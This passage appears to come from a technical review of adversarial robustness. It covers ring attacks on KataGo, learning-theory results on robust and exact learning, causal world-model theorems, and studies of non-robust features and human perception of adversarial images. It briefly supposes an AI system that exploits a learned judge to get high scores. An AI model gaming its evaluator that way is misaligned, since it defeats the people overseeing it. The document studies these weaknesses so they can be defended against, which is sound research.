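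Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network, comparing its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations stayed similar through layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few places in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the activations in those places in much the same way as breaking the ring did. That looks more like an adjustment to a general judgment about groups than a list of memorized positions, though it is one comparison and doesn't show what the network computes there.

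Both readings fit a program that is right about ordinary groups and wrong about many rings. They differ on whether learning some rings should teach it about the rest. So far, learning some rings has helped KataGo only a little with others. After nine rounds, both the ninth attacker and the fresh one still won with rings, which would be surprising if only a few gaps had been left. But the training was also narrow. An attacker that already wins with one weakness gains nothing by finding a second, so each round exposed KataGo to only one or two kinds of ring out of a vast number. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and they suggest more efficient ways of finding attacks as one way to get there. The results are strong evidence against patching one pattern at a time, but much weaker evidence against training on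 thousands of different rings, which nobody has tried.

The amateurs complicate the claim that only a model that is right everywhere is safe. They make far more mistakes than KataGo and would lose an ordinary game to it almost every time, yet they beat the attacker that defeats it. No human or machine knows the best move in every position, so a program can't yet learn perfect play exactly. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask only that a program make no losing blunder that a person would avoid. An amateur meets that standard against the ring attack by understanding how a group gets captured, without being right about most of the rest of the game.

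## Theorems on when full robustness requires learning the concept

Resisting one kind of attack, such as the ring attack in Go, may require learning only part of a concept. Learning theorists have worked out how much of the concept a model must learn as the attacker's reach grows. Their answers depend on how they define robustness and how the learner gets its labels.

The usual standard in learning theory doesn't require the whole concept. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984 as probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. A learner receives random examples from a distribution $D$, labeled by a target concept $c$ from a known class. It then produces a rule $h$, which must satisfy

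$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[h(x) \neq c(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. "Approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$, the share of new inputs that the rule may get wrong. "Probably" refers to $\delta$, the chance that the examples were misleading. The guarantee must hold for every concept in the class and every distribution, and the number of examples may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the number of input values. New inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, so the learner can afford to be wrong about inputs that almost never occur.

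Exact learning requires $h(x) = c(x)$ for every $x$. In the version that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, the learner can make two kinds of queries. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and receives its correct label. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule and either learns that it is correct or receives an input that the rule gets wrong.

### Two ways to measure robust error

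Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied what happens to PAC learning when an attacker can alter the new inputs. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits, and the attacker can flip at most $\rho$ of them. If $B_\rho(x)$ is the set of strings the attacker can reach from $x$, the two common definitions of robust error, or robust risk, are

$$R^E_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(z)\big]$$

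$$R^C_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(x)\big]$$

The exact-in-the-ball risk $R^E$ compares the model's answer on the altered input $z$ with the correct label of $z$, while the constant-in-the-ball risk $R^C$ compares the same answer with the correct label of the original input $x$.

Parity concepts show why this matters. A parity concept labels a string yes if the number of ones in certain positions is odd, so flipping any one of those positions changes the correct label. An attacker with one flip can therefore turn any input into a string with a different correct label, which gives the target concept itself a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible score. A rule that labels every string yes is wrong only when the original label was no. That happens half the time on random strings, so this rule has a risk of 1/2, lower than the target concept's,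 even though it ignores its input.

The target concept always has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero, which is why Gourdeau and colleagues prefer that definition. But computing this risk requires the correct labels of the altered inputs, while the constant-in-the-ball risk requires only the original label. The two risks are equal if the attacker can't reach any input with a different correct label. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, notes that photographs of boats and dogs are well separated in this sense, but a handwritten 3 can easily become an 8.

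### An attacker who can reach every input

As the attacker's reach grows, the two definitions favor opposite kinds of models. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, $B_\rho(x)$ is the whole input space $X$ for every $x$. The exact-in-the-ball risk then becomes

$$R^E(h,c) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\exists z \in X: h(z) \neq c(z)\big] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h = c \text{ on every input} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

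The attacker can turn any input $x$ into any string, so whether a misclassified string $z$ is within reach does not depend on $x$, and the probability of a successful attack must be 0 or 1. One wrong answer among $2^{100}$ strings is enough for complete failure. Under these conditions, full robustness is equivalent to learning the concept exactly. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the best rule is instead one that always gives the same answer.

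The result depends on the attacker's unlimited reach. Suppose a model gets exactly one string of 100 bits wrong and its inputs are random strings. Its robust error is then the share of strings from which the attacker can reach the wrong one:

| Bits the attacker can flip | Robust error from one wrong string |
|---|---|
| 3 | about $1.3 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| 30 | 0.004% |
| 40 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 54% |
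| 60 | 98% |
| 100 | 100% |

An attacker who makes tiny changes to photographs is more like the attacker who can flip 3 bits, while a system that can produce any output to get a high score from a learned judge is more like the one who can flip 100.

### Two bits that always agree

An attacker who can flip just one bit can defeat a learner whose training data lack certain inputs. Suppose each input has two bits, and the label copies one of them. The learner is given this fact but not which bit is copied. In the data the two bits always agree. Half of the examples are 00, labeled no, and half are 11, labeled yes.

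Every example fits both possible concepts. The learner can safely say no to 00 and yes to 11, but it also has to decide what to say to 01 and 10. It has four options:

| Answer to 01 | Answer to 10 | Robust error if the label copies the first bit | Robust error if the label copies the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 0% | 100% |
| yes | no | 100% | 0% |
| no | no | 100% | 100% |
| yes | yes | 100% | 100% |

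Flipping one bit can turn either 00 or 11 into either mixed string, so an adversary can make a rule that mislabels even one mixed string fail on every input. A rule that labels both correctly never fails. All four rules are perfect on unaltered data, so more examples would not help the learner choose among them. If a coin toss decides which bit the label copies, the learner's expected robust error is at least one half. Similarly, photographs in which every cow stands on grass would not show whether the label depends on the cow or the grass.

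Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with an inequality that they also use for their other results. For any concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$ and any rule $h$,

$$R^E_\rho(c_1,c_2) \;\le\; R^E_\rho(c_1,h) + R^E_\rho(c_2,h)$$

because wherever the two concepts give different answers, $h$ must disagree with one of them. In the example the left side is 1, so at least one term on the right is 1/2 or more. This learner knows the perturbation set exactly, unlike the learners who failed for lack of that knowledge. It is missing the correct labels of inputs that the data never contain.

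### No guarantee for every distribution

Data like the contrived two-bit example exist for almost every class of concepts. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if an attacker can flip even one bit, no learner can robustly learn a non-trivial class for all distributions from a polynomial number of random examples, however much computing power it has. A class is trivial if it contains only one concept, or two that give opposite answers to every input, so that one example is enough to identify the correct one.

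The proof relies on the fact that any non-trivial class contains two concepts that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, we must reach a step where the concepts agree on the string before the flip and disagree on the string after it. When nearly all of the data is on the string where they agree, the learner will almost certainly see nothing that distinguishes the concepts, but an attacker can reach an input where they differ by flipping one bit.

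This doesn't contradict Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for known perturbation sets. They used the constant-in-the-ball definition, so their learner knows that every altered input has the same label as the original. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the labels may differ, and random examples might never reveal the labels of the altered inputs.

The theorem also allows the worst possible data distribution, and Gourdeau calls the one in the proof "quite unnatural." The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that robust learning fails on real-world data.

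### How many flipped bits a learner can handle

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore also studied evenly spread data, using monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest classes in learning theory. A monotone conjunction is true exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1. For example, an office might approve an application exactly when documents 2, 5 and 9 are all attached.

Suppose the strings have 1,000 random bits and the list contains 40 positions. About one random string in a trillion has ones in all 40 positions, so a learner with a million examples will almost certainly see only the label "no". If it concludes that the answer is always "no", it does extremely well by the PAC standard, since it errs on only about one input in a trillion.

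Against an attacker who can flip 20 bits, this rule has a robust error of over 50%. In more than half of all strings, at least 20 of the 40 listed bits are already 1, so the attacker can set the rest to 1. The correct answer is then yes, but the rule still outputs no.

A better learning algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. A second concept with a different list of 40 bits would almost certainly have labeled all million examples "no" as well, so the data give no reason to prefer either list. The robust risk between the two concepts is more than one half. By the inequality above, any rule the learner chooses has a robust error of more than a quarter on at least one of them.

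A polynomial number of random examples is enough when the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster than $\log n$, but not, in general, when it grows faster. In the first case, a short list produces many yes examples, from which the learner can recover the list, while a long list is hard for the attacker to complete. The positive result also holds when some strings are more likely than others, as long as flipping one bit never changes a string's probability by more than a fixed factor.

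Gourdeau's thesis shows that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $2^\rho$, so each additional bit the attacker can flip doubles this lower bound. The bound also applies to any class that contains the conjunctions, such as linear classifiers. For large $n$, an attacker can prevent robust learning with far fewer flips than the roughly $\sqrt{n}$ needed in Diochnos and colleagues' theorem.

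### When the shortcut is fragile

Another construction by Gourdeau and colleagues shows how robustness can force a learner to learn a concept that it could otherwise skip:

1. Start with a concept $c$ that is hard to learn, even approximately.
2. Write each bit of the input $2k+1$ times in a row.
3. Add one more bit at the end that gives the correct answer.

An ordinary learner can always be right by reading the last bit. But an attacker who can flip $k$ bits can flip that one, so it is a non-robust feature, one that predicts the label in ordinary data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. The attacker can't change the majority in any block of $2k+1$ copies, so the rest of the string still determines the correct answer. A robust learner has to work out $c$ from those blocks.

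Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, under both definitions of robust risk, an efficient robust learner for the new problem would give an efficient PAC learner for the original concept $c$. So if learning $c$ is computationally infeasible, learning the new problem robustly is too, even though the number of examples needed is modest and doesn't depend on $k$.

Robustness requires learning the concept here, but only in the sense that the robust learner needs a rule that is approximately right on typical inputs, which is weaker than exact learning. The construction deliberately removes every other shortcut, and nobody has shown that photographs lack such shortcuts.

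### Asking for labels

The impossibility results based on a shortage of data assume that the learner gets only random examples. A learner that can make a single membership query can solve the two-bit problem by asking for the label of 01. If that label is 1, the label copies the second bit.

Conjunctions are almost as easy. The learner starts with a string of all ones, which is always labeled yes, then changes one bit to 0 and asks for the label. If the label is no, that bit is on the list. By testing each bit this way, the learner finds the exact list for 1,000-bit strings in 1,000 queries, and the resulting rule has zero exact-in-the-ball risk however many bits the attacker can flip. From random examples, the learner would need about a trillion strings to see its first yes.

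However, the queries must reach far enough from the training data. Gourdeau's thesis considers local membership queries, which are limited to strings near the training examples. With these queries, the resources needed to robustly learn conjunctions on uniformly distributed data still grow exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip.

Local equivalence queries are more powerful. The learner asks whether its rule is right about every string within distance $\lambda$ of a training example, and gets a counterexample if it isn't. If $\lambda$ is smaller than the attacker's reach $\rho$, learning for all distributions remains impossible for many classes. If $\lambda = \rho$, it becomes possible for classes in which a learner can guarantee that it makes only a limited number of mistakes. Whoever answers the queries must therefore be able to check every input the attacker can reach.

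These theorems also assume that every answer is correct. A commenter on Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) doubts that people could give consistently correct answers to train a learned judge. Labeling arbitrary situations would take a lot of work unless the learner needed few examples, and human judgments of what is good may also have adversarial examples.

The number of questions needed depends on the concept. A conjunction on 1,000 bits takes 1,000 questions, but nobody knows a comparable list of questions that would identify "panda" or "good plan." There may be ways to learn these concepts with fewer questions than labeling everything would take, so the comment doesn't prove that the number is impractically large.

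Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Suppose the person labeling the 1,000 strings makes one mistake and says yes when a required bit is missing. The learner removes that bit from its list and will then wrongly accept any string in which only that bit is missing, so it has learned the wrong concept even though it followed the procedure correctly. Having several people label each string would help if their mistakes were random, but not if they all made the same one.

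### Exact learning for reasoning

Attackers aren't the only reason to want a model that is right everywhere. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that general intelligence requires exact learning because it requires deduction, where one false step can ruin the conclusion. The developer of a general-purpose system also can't know what its users will ask. György and colleagues conclude that developers are in effect trying to minimize

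$$L^*(\theta) = \sup_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\big[\ell((x,y),\theta)\big]$$

which is the highest expected loss $\ell$ on any single input $x$, for a model with weights $\theta$. It equals the highest average loss under any distribution of inputs, because a distribution can put all of its weight on the worst input. An attacker who can reach every input sets the same standard.

The paper's example of comparing two numbers shows how far this is from ordinary learning. Each input is a string of 100 bits, read as two 50-bit numbers. A string is positive under one concept if the left number is greater than the right, and under the other if it is greater or equal. Both concepts are linear classifiers, and about half of all strings are positive under each. They differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in $10^{15}$ random strings. With fewer than about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$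 random examples, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of the two concepts.

A learner with a built-in bias toward the right concept could avoid this limit, but standard neural networks can't because they start with no bias toward either label. György and colleagues proved that simple networks trained by gradient descent need at least on the order of $2^{50}$ random examples to learn the "greater or equal" concept in particular.

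If the examples are well chosen, far fewer are needed. A maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, can learn any linear concept on $d$ bits exactly from some set of at most $2d+2$ examples, or 202 for 100 bits. But whoever chooses the examples must already know the concept and how the learner works. Gradient descent also took a very long time to reach the exact solution in the reported experiments.

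Teaching a model the steps of a method helps too. György and colleagues trained a small transformer on logic puzzles with the reasoning written out. Its measured accuracy was 1.0 on puzzles generated like those in training and 0.999 on puzzles generated another way, so it was still not exact. Earlier models that had learned to give only the answer were nearly perfect on one kind of puzzle but failed to generalize to the other.

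Much of their evidence that current methods fall short is out of date. They cite simple arithmetic mistakes and GPT-4's 0.6% success rate at travel planning, but acknowledge that newer models often avoid such failures. They also allow that existing methods might eventually produce exact learning, or systems reliable enough for practical purposes. Their more lasting argument is that even very rare mistakes may be unacceptable once systems can cause catastrophes. But it is hard to confirm that a network makes no such mistakes. For example, checking a network that compares two 50-bit numbers could require testing all $2^{100}$ inputs.

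György and colleagues limit their argument for exact learning to tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic and logic. They exclude tasks where only data define the right answer, such as image and speech recognition, because they say correctness on all new inputs is impossible in general for such tasks.

### When robust agents need a causal model

Robustness can also mean coping with changes in the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to cope with enough such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. It can therefore predict the effects of an intervention, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. Their theorem makes these main assumptions:

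- The agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. This is true of image classification, but not of most control tasks.
- No single way of deciding is best in every possible version of the environment.
- The agent makes the best possible decisions after any intervention on the environment's variables, including random mixtures of interventions. The interventions change each variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others.
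- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt point out that coping with unannounced changes would be at least as hard.

Given these assumptions, someone who knows the payoffs and what the variables are can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff by observing only the agent's decisions. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions.

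The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent must choose between boots and shoes. It gets a payoff of 1 for boots on wet ground or shoes on dry ground, and 0 otherwise. It can't see the weather or the ground, but an experimenter tells it about every intervention. The experimenter wants to find the probability that rain makes the ground wet, which is 0.8.

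1. The experimenter forces rain with probability $q$ and otherwise forces the ground to be dry. Boots now have an expected payoff of $0.8q$, and shoes have $1 - 0.8q$.
2. The experimenter raises $q$ until the agent switches from shoes to boots. This happens when $0.8q = 1/2$, at $q = 0.625$. The experimenter calculates $1/(2 \times 0.625)$ and gets 0.8, the probability that rain makes the ground wet.
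3. The experimenter next prevents rain with probability $q$ and otherwise forces the ground to be wet. If the agent switches at $q \approx 0.556$, the ground stays dry without rain with a probability of 0.9.
4. The ground is wet 80% of the time with rain and 10% without, so rain affects the ground. The model has no loops, so the ground can't also affect the rain.
5. Finally, the experimenter leaves the weather alone with probability $q$ and otherwise forces the ground to be wet. A switch at $q \approx 0.725$ means that the ground is normally wet 31% of the time, which implies that it rains 30% of the time.

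The experimenter now has the complete causal model after observing only the agent's decisions about footwear. Those decisions must therefore contain the information in the model, however the agent produces them. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores the model in any recognizable form.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that face many goals in one unchanging environment. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

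$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome has a probability of 0.5, the method can estimate that probability to within about 0.11 from an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of up to 51 steps. The method has the agent choose between two goals it can't achieve together, and the choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a version of the method worked well even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

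Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. The theorem also does not establish whether an agent uses its model to plan.

Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a changed environment. If two things always change together, an agent can plan without knowing which causes the other. Once someone intervenes on one of them, the agent needs to know which is the cause.

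Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs rely on telling the agent which goal or environment it faces. It studies agents that aren't told this, so whatever they know about the environment must be in their memory.

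### Why pixel noise is different

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires robustness to interventions on all of the variables that affect the payoff. They list adversarial perturbations among the changes their framework can describe, but an attacker who changes pixels intervenes only on the image. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an image classifier robust to these attacks must understand what causes its images. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer interventions would still have some causal knowledge, but less of it.

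A model may need to learn very little about causes to resist small pixel changes. A linear classifier that compares the brightness of two halves of a picture can do so without any model of why one half is brighter. Robustness to the theorem's interventions doesn't guarantee robustness to small pixel changes either, because the theorem's agents know about each intervention. An agent that handles every change it is told about could still be fooled by unannounced noise.

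Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. Noise in an X-ray changes the picture but not the patient, so a model can learn to ignore it without knowing any of this. A learned judge that scores an AI system's plans is more like the doctor, because the plans would change the world and the judge has to predict the results.

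## What the true concept could be

Learning theorists assume the target concept is given and study what it takes to learn it. For a real task, someone first has to decide what makes a label correct, and there are at least three possible standards.

In Go, a mathematical rule determines the correct label. Whether a group of stones can escape capture follows from the position, whatever the players believe. For a photograph or an X-ray, the label could instead depend on what caused the input. A picture would then show a panda if a panda stood in front of the camera, and an X-ray would show pneumonia if the patient had it. Or the label could depend on human judgment, so that a picture shows a panda if people who look at it carefully say it does.

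In ordinary photographs, the object that was photographed and the object people see are nearly always the same, but an attacker can alter a picture so that they differ. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that whether a number is prime has an objectively correct answer, even if people are bad at guessing it. The correct label for a perturbed photograph is much harder to define, because the photograph probably no longer matches any real scene. Like most researchers, they keep the label that people gave the original picture and assume that the perturbation is too small to change it.

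### Patterns that people do not use

The panda that becomes a "gibbon" makes it look as if networks pick up nonsense. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of what they pick up is real. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks, scaled so that its average over the data is zero. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

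$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still points the right way after the attacker's worst change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but an adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones, since both reduce errors.

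To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They started with an ordinary network and a training photograph, for example of a dog.
2. They picked a new class, such as "cat", and changed the photograph slightly until the network called it a cat.
3. They stored the altered photograph with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
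4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered photographs alone and tested it on ordinary ones with their usual labels.

They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes. In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, the old label determined the new one, so that, for example, every dog became a "cat".

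| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label set by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 10% or 11%. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned from what people see in those pictures would call every real dog a cat and get almost every test photograph wrong. The accuracy has to come from the perturbations, which must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real cats. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because a perturbation can make a picture look very slightly like a cat. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it accounts for a small amount of the accuracy.

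Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Networks use any pattern that predicts the label, and people call it a mistake when a network uses a pattern they don't use themselves. This also explains why the same perturbation fools different networks, since they learn many of the same patterns from similar data.

If the concept is whatever caused the picture, non-robust features are legitimate evidence about it, just as ears and fur are. But an attacker can reverse these features without changing the animal, so a model that relies on them can be accurate and still be wrong about many inputs the attacker can produce. Non-robust features also explain only some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use them, and a network trained on those examples learns nothing useful about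 ordinary photographs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, where they call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of learning. They made one set of images containing only the features an ordinary network uses (non-robust features) and another containing only those an adversarially trained network uses (robust features). They gave both sets to methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise, and tested how well a simple classifier could label images from what each method had learned. They compared each method's score, including that of ordinary training with labels, with its own score on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of normal accuracy with every method, while the non-robust features kept 31% with the worst one.

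They took both the robust and the non-robust features from a network trained with labels. This could give that kind of training an advantage with the non-robust features, but the robust features worked with every method. The same team found that training on the "robust" images gives little real robustness under AutoAttack, which weakens a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that had suggested otherwise. The result with the wrong labels still stands. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, reporting that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns people recognize.

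### Signal, noise and artifacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks there is a third option besides real features and noise. Buckner compares some non-robust features to lens flare. A flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light source is, so it helps with prediction, but the streak comes from the camera and isn't in the scene itself. Signal-processing engineers call this an artifact, and a network could also produce artifacts when it processes images.

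A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artifact. Many birds have a fourth kind of color receptor and see strong contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dull to most people. Those contrasts are real and matter to other birds.

Buckner connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone can't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that had been useful to their ancestors. A network has no such history, so it may generalize from properties that seem as unnatural to us as grue. Some of these properties might serve science better than ours, for example in predicting how proteins fold.

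Buckner suggests three ways to tell artifacts from real features. Researchers can trace a feature to a particular design choice in the network, check whether very different methods find the same feature, or see whether changing it changes anything else. Results on the second test conflict so far. Networks of different designs share many non-robust features, but according to Li and colleagues, these features are much less useful to methods that learn without labels. The third test suits proteins better than photographs, because altering a chain of amino acids can change how it folds, while no change to a photograph affects the animal in it. Buckner adds that whether a feature counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose, since some film directors include lens flares deliberately.

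### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also fail by being too stable, keeping its answer when the correct answer changes. This is called an invariance error. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how far this can go by building an image classifier that can run backward. The network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backward.

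The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. A search produced similar pictures for a standard network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class a perceptual manifold. So this set can include pictures of almost anything. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

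If the attacker can change a picture without limit, any misclassified picture is an invariance error relative to some other picture. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for invariance errors within the limits that defenders use. They used MNIST digits, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and defended models often allow changes of up to 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel.

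For each of 100 digits, their software found a digit of another class, rotated and shifted it to line up with the original, and blended the original toward it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit. At a limit of 0.4, 37% of the software's attacks and 88% of the hand edits succeeded.

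They tested a model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make its answer differ from the original label. On the software's 100 digits, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers only constant-in-the-ball robustness.

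Undefended networks did better on this test. Among the software's successful attacks at a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that limit never did. Training for larger changes made the problem worse, and even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. Showing the networks rotated and shifted digits during training helped but did not close the gap.

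These overly stable networks still score well on normal tests because MNIST contains patterns that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels in an image predicts fairly well whether it is an 8, and this pattern survives changes of 0.4 per pixel. Yet having many bright pixels doesn't make a digit an 8. A model can therefore be provably robust within a perturbation set by relying on the wrong pattern, which is direct evidence against the claim that such robustness requires learning the true concept. Tramèr and colleagues admit that MNIST is an unusual case. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist such large changes.

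### Choosing the perturbation set

Invariance errors suggest that a trainer needs the concept before training starts. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a change of size 19, measured as Euclidean distance, while random noise of the same size is invisible. Training on changes up to a limit below 19 leaves out some harmless noise, but a limit above 19 teaches the model to call the pineapple a goldfinch. The best limit also differs from picture to picture, because a small object is easier to cover up than a large one. Someone who knew exactly how far an attacker could go from every picture before the right answer changed would already have most of the concept, because they would know where the borders between the classes run.

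Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this for distance measures. A measure $d$ is aligned with the target concept $c$ if inputs with the same label are always closer than inputs with different labels:

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad c(x_1) = c(x) \neq c(x_2)$$

Constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given the measure and one labeled example of each class, a classifier can label every input correctly by giving it the label of the closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned measure if we set the distance between two inputs to 0 when it labels them alike and 1 when it doesn't.

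The proof is sound, but the definition is demanding: it requires a photo of a panda from behind in the snow to be closer to a photo of a panda's face than any photo of a gibbon is. Adversarial training requires only that no altered image in the perturbation set has a different correct label. A limit of 1/255 almost always ensures this, and it contains no information about pandas. The lemma shows that specifying every harmless change requires the concept, but some of these changes are easy to specify. A model may generalize from those to others, as adversarially trained networks do to some extent.

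The paper's conclusion is also more cautious than its lemma. It suggests that relying on limits of this kind "may be inherently futile" for resisting arbitrary adversarial examples. That seems fair for a fixed limit on pixel changes, but it doesn't follow that a trainer has to know the whole concept in advance.

### Whether people have the concept

If human judgment defines the concept, the argument assumes that small perturbations don't change people's judgments. People are much more robust to such perturbations than ordinary networks are, but not perfectly robust.

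Elsayed and colleagues added a layer that imitates the blur of the human eye to ten networks, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They showed the perturbed pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an airplane, and they leaned toward the class that the perturbation was meant to suggest. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

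Adversarial changes still affect people when there is no time limit, but more weakly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of one picture, with changes of 2/255 to 16/255, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People were slightly biased toward the version that networks favored, by about 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale where guessing gives zero. Neither choice was wrong, so the experiment shows that the changes influence people's choices, not that they cause errors.

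Researchers disagree about how much people and networks see alike. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like static. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied a lot across people and images, and fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers.

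How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on the kind of network used to design it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations with a Euclidean size of at most 30, or roughly 20/255 per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 color image. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animals. About 90% of their answers did not match the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

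Whether these people made a mistake depends on which candidate for the concept is right. If the label depends on what was in front of the camera, they were wrong, because the original photograph showed a dog. If it depends on human judgment, and careful viewers agree that the altered picture shows a bird, then a network that labels it a bird is correct. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem. To show that an image fools people who have plenty of time to look at it, researchers would need a better source of truth than human labels.

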